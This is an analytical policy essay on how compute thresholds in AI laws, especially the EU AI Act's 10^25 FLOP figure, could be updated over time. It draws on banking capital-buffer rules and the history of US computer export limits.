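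In the example, the frontier-relative threshold in year 2 is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which excludes the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25. A year earlier, the same rule covered a model trained with only 2 × 10^25. If algorithms have also become three times as efficient, the excluded model performs like a year 1 model trained with 10.8 × 10^25, which is better than all but one of the models released that year. If a regulator had good reason to watch a model that capable in year 1, it needs a new reason to stop watching one in year 2.

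Heim and Koessler give several reasons to raise a threshold or lower it more slowly. A regulator who covers models as a precaution, because nobody knows what they can do, can raise the threshold once tests show that models of that size are harmless. Society may also get better at defending itself, for example if AI helps defenders find software flaws faster than attackers can use them. For this reason, they treat algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. But the threshold may instead need to be lower, because attackers may become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and the defences may not arrive.

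Heim and Koessler also give cost as a reason for raising the threshold. As chips become cheaper and algorithms better, more start-ups and universities can train models above a given threshold, so the total cost of compliance and supervision rises. But cheaper chips don't change how dangerous a 10^26 FLOP model is. A regulator who raises the threshold to save money is therefore accepting more risk, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. That may be a sensible trade, but the regulator should describe it as a trade, not as an update to reflect the state of the art.

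Maldonado proposes a capability-based definition that is also meant to keep the category small. If the required level of ability stays the same, the category grows, because more developers reach that level every year. Keeping it small requires raising the level over time, which makes the definition relative to the frontier, with benchmark scores in place of compute.

The most practical solution is probably to use two thresholds, each with its own duties. The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance describes such proposals, including a 2024 bill that would have required registration and benchmark tests for models with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those with more. A capability-anchored threshold could trigger a light duty, such as reporting incidents, which in the example would apply to five models and then six. The frontier-relative threshold could trigger an annual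 audit, which would apply to four models each year. The audits would then continue to cover the newest abilities, while the regulator would still receive incident reports about models that had fallen behind the frontier.

### How fast coverage could grow

The figures in the example are invented, but forecasts based on real models show the same pattern. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used 2017 to 2023 data from Epoch AI's database of notable models to build scenarios for how later releases would be spread across levels of training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (both 90 percent ranges). They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

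The number of covered models is much steadier under a frontier-relative threshold. If the law covered every new model whose training compute was within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the median forecast.

Epoch AI's list gives a rough check on the higher numbers. Epoch places 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and names another 22 that are probably below but that it can't rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so the total for late 2026 must be higher. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month at or above that level. If they kept up that pace from mid-2025, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028. That is within Kumar and Manning's range, so the lower end of their forecast doesn't require the pace to increase.

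Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It projects the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below that maximum as it has been in the past. Maldonado cites its median projections for 2027 and 2030, which rise from 30 to 235 models above 10^26 FLOP. Steady growth between those figures would give about 120 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range for that threshold. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

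Epoch is also less certain that a frontier-relative count would stay steady. In its median case, the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by 11 percent a year and reaches 11 in 2030. But Epoch calls the historical trend weak. It considers 3 models plausible if only one or two companies can afford the largest runs, and 56 if investment booms and spreads widely. A frontier-relative rule keeps the count from growing just because all companies scale up together, but the count still depends on how many companies stay close behind the leader.

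Both of Epoch's counts leave out further versions built on the same training run, so a law that treats each heavily retrained version as a new model would cover more models. But audits apply to developers. About a dozen companies made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and most of the growth could come from the same companies releasing more models. In that case, a tenfold rise in covered models would increase the number of audits by much less than that.

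Both forecasts also date from the spring of 2025, well before Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. If efficient training spreads, fixed thresholds will cover fewer models than the forecasts suggest. A frontier-relative threshold could then miss capable models too. If one company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at one tenth of that would be 10^26 FLOP, which would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models despite their abilities.

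### A precedent from banking

Bank regulators have used a published indicator to guide a requirement for more than a decade. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, created the countercyclical capital buffer. Regulators make banks hold more capital, the part of their funding that absorbs losses, when lending has grown too fast. They relax the requirement in a downturn so that banks can use that capital to cover losses and keep lending.

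The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation in three steps. The national authority first divides all credit to households and non-financial companies by the country's GDP. It then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio, which leaves the credit-to-GDP gap in percentage points. Finally, it converts the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk:

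- gap below 2: buffer = 0
- gap from 2 to 10: buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2)
- gap above 10: buffer = 2.5

The guide gives 0.3125 × 4 = 1.25 percent for a gap of 6, halfway between 2 and 10. The buffer rises gradually, so a small change in the data changes the requirement only slightly, whereas crossing a compute threshold triggers a whole set of duties at once.

The Committee chose the credit-to-GDP gap because it gave better warning of past crises than the alternatives it tested, such as GDP growth, property prices, bank profits and the cost of borrowing. It also used past crises to set the points 2 and 10. AI regulators have no comparable record of disasters to test an indicator against, so they would have to choose their numbers with much less evidence.

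Even with that evidence, the Committee did not make the formula binding. Authorities have to calculate and publish the guide, but they set the actual buffer by judgement and explain how they reached it. The guidance warns, for example, that the ratio can rise merely because GDP has fallen.

Regulators have seldom followed the guide when they changed the buffer. Five euro-area countries announced increases in 2018. Babić and Fahr (2019), in *Shelter from the storm*, report that the guide was above zero in only two of them and that none of the five chose the rate it gave.

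| Country | Rate from the guide | Rate announced in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Slovakia | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| Ireland | 0% | 1% |
| Lithuania | 0% | 1% |
| Luxembourg | 0% | 0.25% |

The longer record looks similar. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, studied the buffer rates set by EU countries, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. The guide was zero in at least three quarters of their observations, and most actual rates were also zero, so the two often agreed by default. But the rules-based approach explained only about 5 percent of the variation in rates. A better predictor was whether a country had decided to keep some buffer in normal times, whatever the indicator showed. Those countries set rates about one percentage point higher.

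Regulators had a decent reason to depart from the guide. The long lending boom before 2008 had pushed up the trend, so credit afterwards looked low by comparison and the gap stayed negative for years. A frontier-relative compute threshold has the same flaw because it measures each model against the recent past. After a period of very fast growth, a model that would have been alarming before looks ordinary.

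Discretion also has drawbacks. Döme and Sigmund calculated that if European regulators had applied the formula mechanically before the crisis, banks would have held almost €290 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006. Governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions. The €290 billion is an upper bound because it assumes banks had no spare capital to count toward the buffer. Regulators later found the formula inadequate, but it would have worked well in the crisis that inspired it.

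The precedent supports publishing a guide for AI thresholds but gives little reason to expect officials to follow it. A legislature that wants the threshold to move has to make the formula the default, so that the new number takes effect unless an official publishes a reason to change it. Under the Basel arrangement, by contrast, the requirement stays the same until someone acts.

### Floors and ceilings

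An automatic rule can produce absurd results if the data are wrong or the industry changes. Limits written into the law reduce that danger:

new threshold = the lower of the ceiling and (the higher of the floor and the formula's result)

A floor matters most for a capability-anchored rule, because the threshold would otherwise keep falling until it covered university projects. The banking equivalent is the minimum buffer that some countries keep in normal times. The Covid-19 pandemic gave them a reason to want one, since it hit economies where lending had not been excessive and regulators had therefore built up little buffer to release. Lithuania based its minimum on an estimate of harm rather than on the credit trend. It chose 1 percent because stress tests suggested that past downturns had cost banks about that much on average.

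A ceiling matters most for a frontier-relative rule, because it can stop the threshold from rising past models with a known dangerous ability. Suppose tests in the example show that such an ability appears at 8 × 10^25 FLOP in year 1. With algorithms improving threefold, it appears at about 2.7 × 10^25 in year 2. The frontier-relative formula gives 6 × 10^25 that year, but the ceiling holds the threshold at 2.7 × 10^25. The law then covers five models, including one at 3.6 × 10^25 that the formula alone would exempt. After that, the ceiling keeps falling while the formula's result rises, so the ceiling sets the threshold every year. A legislature that adds a ceiling in effect gives priority to covering known dangers over keeping the list of regulated companies short.

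The law can also limit each change to the threshold, for instance to a factor of four. This gives officials time to check whether a jump in the data reflects a real training run or a bad estimate.

### Notice periods

Under the Basel guidance, regulators announce an increase in the capital buffer up to 12 months ahead, so that banks have time to raise capital. A cut takes effect immediately. An AI regulator following the same approach would give developers notice before a lower threshold starts to cover them, and would immediately release those who fall below a raised threshold.

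Giving notice before tightening a rule also makes sense for AI, since a company needs time to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. The case for relaxing a rule immediately is less convincing. Bank regulators cut the capital buffer immediately because a shortage of capital in a crisis can stop banks from lending, but no similar emergency would follow if an AI company completed one unnecessary audit. AI regulators would need to act quickly if they discovered that smaller models were more dangerous than they had thought, and a year's notice would then delay protection. A law could set different notice periods for different duties. After a threshold is lowered, incident reporting could start within weeks and audits after a year.

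Giving notice also makes any moving threshold out of date by the time it applies. In the example, a frontier-relative threshold calculated from year 1 data and applied a year later would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^25, and would cover five models instead of four.

### Separate triggers for moving up and down

If a threshold follows every change in the data, a developer can repeatedly move in and out of coverage. Suppose a law sets its threshold at one-tenth of the largest run, and the best estimate of that run is 60 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is then 6 × 10^25, and the law covers a developer with a model at 6.2 × 10^25. If Epoch AI revises its estimate to 64 × 10^25, the threshold rises to 6.4 × 10^25 and the developer is no longer covered. A later revision to 58 × 10^25 lowers the threshold to 5.8 × 10^25, and the developer is covered again. Neither revision is large for estimates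 that can be wrong by a factor of three, yet the developer has lost and regained a full set of duties without changing anything.

The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the conditions for raising and lowering the threshold. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. A law might reset the threshold to one tenth of the largest run's compute only when the threshold has fallen below one twentieth of that compute or risen above one fifth. With a threshold of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nothing would change until the estimate of the largest run went above 120 × 10^25 or below 30 × 10^25. This makes the rule coarser, since the threshold can be wrong by a factor of two before anyone corrects it.

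The same idea can apply to each developer. A company could become subject to audits when one of its models reaches the threshold, and remain so until its largest model has been below half the threshold for two years. This would also help auditors, who learn more from following a company over time than from a single visit.

The conditions for raising and lowering a threshold can also use different indicators. The Basel Committee found that the credit-to-GDP gap was a good indicator of when to build up the buffer but could be too slow to show when to release it, because credit often keeps growing after trouble starts. For the release, it suggested watching bank losses and signs of stress in financial markets. A compute threshold could likewise rise only when the number of covered models passes a limit and tests have found the smallest of them harmless. It could fall when a single test or incident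 gives strong evidence of a dangerous ability in a model below it.

Triggers only work if someone checks them. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to examine the threshold at least every couple of months, and the Basel guidance recommends quarterly decisions on the buffer because most of the data arrive quarterly. The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance cites a survey which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review a rule when they had a clear deadline, such as "at least every" so many years.

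## Data lags and late updates

Notice periods are only the last part of the delay between a training run and a threshold that reflects it. Before the notice period begins, the run has to finish, someone has to estimate its size, and officials have to act on the estimate.

### Five stages of delay

Leading models have trained for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and testing before release takes more time. Several of the largest developers no longer publish training times, so outsiders can't tell how long the newest models took to train.

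Public compute estimates lag model releases. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports a lag of "a handful of months" for Epoch AI's database. The paper's forecast dates from April 2025 but leaves out all of 2024 because that year's data was probably incomplete.

Developers could shorten this stage by publishing their own figures, but few now do. Stanford HAI notes that developers of recent American models have not directly reported training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on openness and found that training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions may explain part of the fall, but some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed a total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure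 in 2025.

Published figures also change. The AI Index chapter, which uses a copy of Epoch's database from February 2026, counts 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025. The web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35. A difference that large could move a threshold based on the number of models. Epoch's margin of error is the best guide to how much compute estimates might be revised, and it is a factor of three even for confident estimates. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, an error of that size equals almost nine months of growth. A regulator could avoid most of these revisions by requiring developers to report their planned total training compute when training starts.

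The EU and the American states have not yet changed their thresholds, so the best evidence of how long the official stages take comes from US export controls on computers. In August 2001 an industry group asked for a higher limit, and the President's report justifying one followed about four months later, in late December. Adopting a finding takes longer when other governments must agree. In 2004 American officials reviewed how they measured computer performance, but the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates export controls, did not adopt the result until December 2005.

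Each member then has to change its own rules. The US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) four months after that agreement. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) came nine months after members agreed on the limits in December 2015, and its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) came 14 months after the 2021 decisions.

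There may also be a delay between when a rule is adopted and when it applies. California's SB 53 began to apply about three months after it became law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) export rule on AI chips and models took effect in January 2025 but gave companies until mid-May to comply with most of it.

The table adds up these delays in months, taking "a handful" as three to six. The figure for training is a minimum.

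| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training to release | 3 | 3 |
| Release to public estimate | 3 | 6 |
| Estimate to official finding | 4 | 12 |
| Finding to legal change | 4 | 14 |
| Legal change to effective date | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 39 |

### What the delay costs

Suppose the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, and the total lag is L years. A law sets its threshold at a fraction f of the largest run, but the data is L years old. The largest run was smaller then by a factor of g^L, so:

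actual threshold = f × (largest run today / g^L) = intended threshold / g^L

With g = 4.5 and L = 1.5, the threshold is too low by a factor of 4.5^1.5, or about 9.5. A law meant to cover models within a factor of ten of the largest run would instead cover those within a factor of 95.

For a capability-anchored threshold, the delay has the opposite effect. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, an outdated threshold is too high by a factor of a^L. With a threefold annual gain and the same lag, that factor is 3^1.5, or about 5.2. If the right threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the legal threshold would still be 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer could train a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP without any duties.

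| Yearly change | Error after 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs grow 4-fold | 2.0 | 8 | 64 |
| Training runs grow 4.5-fold | 2.1 | 9.5 | 91 |
| Training runs grow 6-fold | 2.4 | 15 | 216 |
| Efficiency improves 3-fold | 1.7 | 5.2 | 27 |

These are the errors on the day a new threshold takes effect, and they grow until the next threshold replaces it. With yearly updates, a lag of 1.5 years becomes 2.5 years just before each update, and at 4.5-fold annual growth the error rises from a factor of 9.5 to a factor of 43. Keeping the error below a factor of two would require a total lag of less than about five and a half months. Training a model and publishing an estimate of its compute can take that long, even before any official acts.

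The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. But its summary page, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely above Epoch's figure for Grok-3 from February 2025. At fivefold growth, the record would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP within a year of Grok-3.

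Either developers have stopped making their largest runs much bigger, or they have made bigger ones that outsiders can't measure. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models fits the first explanation, at least for that company. If growth in single runs has stalled, an old frontier-relative threshold is still roughly right, but an old capability-anchored one becomes less accurate as methods improve and has to be lowered. The case for fast updates is therefore stronger for capability-anchored thresholds.

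### Thirty years of limits on computer exports

The United States requires licences to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, partly because such machines can help design weapons. In the early 1990s, officials began to measure computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which, unlike training compute, is a measure of speed. As ordinary machines became faster, they reached the limit, and the government had to raise it. Most of the figures in the table come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

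| Year of decision | Limit for exports to countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2005 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |
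| 2021 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

From 1992 to 2002 the limit roughly doubled each year on average. AI training compute has grown more than twice as fast, so the same delays would leave an AI regulator's threshold further out of date.

In November 1997 Congress made the export threshold for computers slower to change. It required exporters to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of the riskier countries. The President could raise that level only by sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover how easily other countries could supply such machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security.

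In August 2000 the President raised the licensing limit to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the waiting period kept the notification level at 12,500 until 26 February 2001, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). By then the President had announced another increase, and the notification level rose to 85,000 on 20 March, so the 28,000 level that exporters had waited six months for applied for only 22 days. Congress had meanwhile cut the wait to 60 days for later changes (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, as amended).

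Congress had time to examine each change during the wait, but the reports it received contained little useful information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had to review the reports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that they covered only some military uses and did not explain how specific uses would affect national security. GAO also judged the whole system ineffective. Buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Raising the limit could not solve this, because the rule measured each machine separately.

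The government made a different mistake in 2002, when it raised the limit too early. The President's report predicted that computers of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early that year and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was doing so. Officials had relied on what the industry told them instead of carrying out a formal study. The Commerce Department disagreed and said it had reviewed the market thoroughly, but it gave GAO no supporting documents.

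Replacing MTOPS as the measure took much longer than changing the threshold. In 1995, a study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense found that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. Experts suggested alternatives from 1999, including counting processors, but each was hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. The new measure took effect in April 2006, more than ten years after the study.

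The US government's newer formula for rating computers counts only high-precision arithmetic, because the old one also counted simpler operations and could overstate an ordinary machine's scientific ability by a factor of two. The newer formula multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which handle many numbers with one instruction and suit scientific work, and by 0.3 for others. A vector machine therefore reached the limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second at a peak speed of about 0.8 trillion, and other machines reached it at 2.5 trillion. An AI law could similarly give more weight to reinforcement learning than to pre-training. But the government had test results for both kinds of computer. Epoch AI and its co-authors warned that nobody has comparable figures for the stages of AI training.

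GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the change to the new measure still did not fully address the three subjects Congress had listed.

Officials also missed some of the numbers they were supposed to update. One section of the export rules contained a separate limit of 500 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that this limit had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit rose. An AI law can avoid this by stating its threshold once and having every other provision refer to it.

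### Remedies and their cost in legal certainty

ARI, an advocacy group, argues that any federal AI law should let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change. Delegating that power avoids the wait for Congress, but the history of export controls shows that an agency still needs good data and a reason to act on time.

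A law can offset the remaining lag by adding expected growth to old data. If the forecast growth rate is h, the rule becomes:

threshold = f × largest run in the data × h^L

The error then falls from g^L to (g/h)^L. Suppose the law assumes 4.5-fold growth and the lag is 1.5 years. If growth is actually sixfold, the threshold is about 1.5 times too low, and if it is threefold, about 1.8 times too high. Both errors are much smaller than the 9.5-fold error that 4.5-fold growth would cause without a forecast. But if growth has stopped, a threshold meant to be one tenth of the largest run would be 95 percent of it, and the law would cover little besides that run. A more cautious forecast, such as twofold growth, reduces that error and still corrects for part of the lag.

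A forecast reduces legal certainty only slightly if the law states the growth rate, since developers can calculate the threshold in advance, but they can't do so if an agency revises the forecast every year. The source of the forecast also matters, as the failed prediction about ten computer companies showed. A simpler form of forecast is to add a margin for future growth to the threshold. In 2021 the Wassenaar states raised the computer limit by a factor of 2.4, which they expected to last a few years. With training runs growing 4.5-fold a year, the same margin would last seven months.

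Another option is to let changes take effect automatically unless the legislature objects. The legislature then doesn't have to pass a bill each time, but developers don't know which threshold will apply until the period for objections ends. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a 60-day wait makes the threshold about 1.3 times too low, and a 180-day wait about 2.1 times. A 60-day wait seems acceptable for a chance to stop a bad change. In the US federal system, the objection has to be a new law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an agency's decision by a vote of its own. The President can veto that law, which weakens the check.

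An interim power to designate individual models is the fastest way to deal with urgent cases. If tests show that a model below the threshold has a dangerous ability, the regulator can impose duties on its developer while the slower revision continues. The EU has such a power, but the American state laws don't. This option reduces legal certainty the most, because a developer can stay below the published number and still become subject to the law. Published criteria, written reasons and an expiry date for each designation would reduce that uncertainty. The regulator also has to know about a model before it can designate it.

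Expiry dates are meant to force a review, but they work badly if the legislature doesn't act. The Export Administration Act, the main law behind US export controls on computers, expired in August 1994. The President kept the controls in force under emergency powers and was still renewing them annually in 2000. An AI law without such a fallback would lapse, and developers would have to prepare for an audit that might never be required. It is safer to let only the threshold expire and have the law name the number or formula that replaces it.

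Defaults for missed deadlines work on the same principle. Under the 1997 export law, an exporter could make an individual shipment without a licence if no agency objected within ten days of the exporter's notice. A threshold law could say that if the agency publishes no decision by 1 October, the formula's result applies from 1 January. Developers would know both the date and the calculation, so they would face less legal uncertainty than if they had to wait for an agency that might not act. However, an error in the data could become law if the agency doesn't correct it.

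That danger is greater when the default raises the threshold, because one mistaken estimate of the largest run could release many developers from their duties. A legislature could therefore let the default lower the threshold as far as a fixed floor, but require an official to confirm any large increase. If the official did nothing, some developers would face unnecessary duties for a while.

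## How the EU can change its 10^25 threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires a change only "when necessary" and sets no deadline. The article gives two examples of what could make a change necessary: better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

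Other powers in the Act have deadlines. The Commission must review the list of high-risk AI uses every year, according to its FAQ. The July 2026 amendments, which mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems, also gave it until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on systems that product-safety laws already cover. That deadline is in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Legislators did not use these amendments to set a similar deadline for the compute threshold.

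### Notification and rebuttal

The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, so a notice can arrive months before training ends. The notice should state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute in case later training pushes the model over.

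If providers comply, the Commission has much better data than outside researchers do. It doesn't have to wait for Epoch AI to estimate the size of a training run, so most of the data lag disappears for models above the threshold. The remaining delay is the time officials take to act.

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider has to prove this, and would normally use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Good safeguards don't help, because a model with safeguards still presents the risk that they are meant to reduce. The provider has to carry out all the duties while it waits for an answer, and if the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end only from that day on.

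Rebuttals could relax the rule without changing the number. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the guidelines interpret this as a level that changes over time. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have struggled to justify an exemption in 2024, but could make a reasonable case in late 2026. This is a slow way to correct an outdated threshold, though, because each provider has to argue its own case and officials have to assess every one.

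### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many businesses and other users the model reaches. The benchmark criterion includes the model's autonomy and its access to tools, which the Commission says "can be decisive". The Commission can therefore consider abilities that come from how a developer runs a model.

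The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the panel had only recently held its first meeting, about a year after the duties began to apply.

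The duties start as soon as the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. A designation has no expiry date, so a provider that never asks could remain subject to the duties long after its model has fallen behind the most advanced models.

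The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model first met the condition.

The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model by decision, though secondary reports conflict on this. Neither its FAQ nor its announcement of the start of enforcement names a designated model. The FAQ is weaker evidence because parts of it predate February 2026. Some of the confusion may come from the word "designated", since a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP joins the class without any decision.

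Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The enforcement announcement doesn't mention such a list. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many models the threshold covers, which is the figure they most need to judge whether the threshold is out of date.

### What counts toward 10^25

The guidelines start from a broad rule, that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They then list exceptions.

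| Counts toward the total | Doesn't need to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training of the model itself | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
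| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something |

A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the developer had made the synthetic data public, the total for the same model would be 8.5 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply.

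Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The guidelines' 30 percent error margin makes the threshold slightly imprecise. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 10^25, so a careful regulator would look at estimates from about 7.7 × 10^24 upward.

The guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as a single model, even if it sells the results under new names. Later reinforcement learning therefore adds to the same compute total, and a model can cross the threshold after its release. This also keeps down the number of covered models, since five versions from one run count as one. But it can delay the duties, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, and a product released today can share that grace period if it comes from an old enough run.

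A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the original has systemic risk and the company doesn't know and can't estimate its training compute, the limit is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a sixth of the limit in the example above. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed these limits in 2025, but it thought the number might grow.

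The fallback limit would change with the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, the limit would rise to about 1.7 × 10^25, and fewer modifiers would take on duties.

### How a delegated act works

Article 97 of the AI Act sets the procedure for changing the threshold. The Commission first consults experts named by each member state, with no time limit set by the AI Act. It then adopts a delegated act making the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments are represented. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either stops the delegated act, but neither can rewrite it. If both say early that they won't object, it can enter into force sooner.

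The objection period is short compared with past delays in export controls. If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a three-month wait leaves a threshold set relative to the frontier too low by a factor of about 1.5. An act adopted at the start of April 2026 could have entered into force by the start of July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began. With an extension, it would have entered into force by the start of October.

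The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, which includes the 2026 changes to Article 97. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the current period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, which gives the Commission a reason to seek political support before it changes the threshold substantially.

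A delegated act is only one of several ways to change which models the Act covers.

| Route | What it can change | Who can stop or correct it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 51(3) | The 10^25 figure, and the benchmarks and indicators used with it | Parliament or Council | Up to three months after adoption, or six with an extension |
| Delegated act under Article 52(4) | The criteria in Annex XIII | Parliament or Council | The same |
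| Designation | The status of one model | The Commission, if the provider asks for reassessment | Immediate once the provider is informed |
| New guidelines | The Commission's view of what compute counts | The EU's Court of Justice, in a case before it | Less than three months in 2025, from consultation to publication |
| Ordinary legislation | Any part of the Act, including the duties | Parliament or Council | No fixed time |

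The Commission has already changed a different threshold quickly. Its guidelines also set a threshold for which models count as general-purpose, a class with lighter duties such as documentation. The consultation draft set it at 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, and the final version set it at 10^23. The Commission explained that the draft had relied partly on models built for research by universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. It could make this tenfold increase between April and July 2025 because the threshold appears only in guidelines, which aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

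The Commission could use guidelines to change what counts as training compute, but not to change the 10^25 figure, which is in the Act. The guidelines already say that their list of exceptions may change as technology develops. Counting the training of reward models, for example, would move some models that are now just below the threshold above it. Changing the guidelines would be faster than adopting a delegated act, but Parliament and the Council would have no chance to object.

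### What has happened since 2025

Before the guidelines appeared, the Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts to study the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews of the number. They advised against trying to follow a fixed level of capability, because improving algorithms make that harder every year. They admitted that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, and their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

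Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives a rough idea of where this target would put the threshold. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates, 19 were at or above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and six were at or above 4.6 × 10^25, so a threshold that covered 10 to 20 of them would have been between those values. The American threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two. Larger models released since then would push the right value up, but the list suggests that the EU could have met the experts' goal at that time with less than a tenfold increase.

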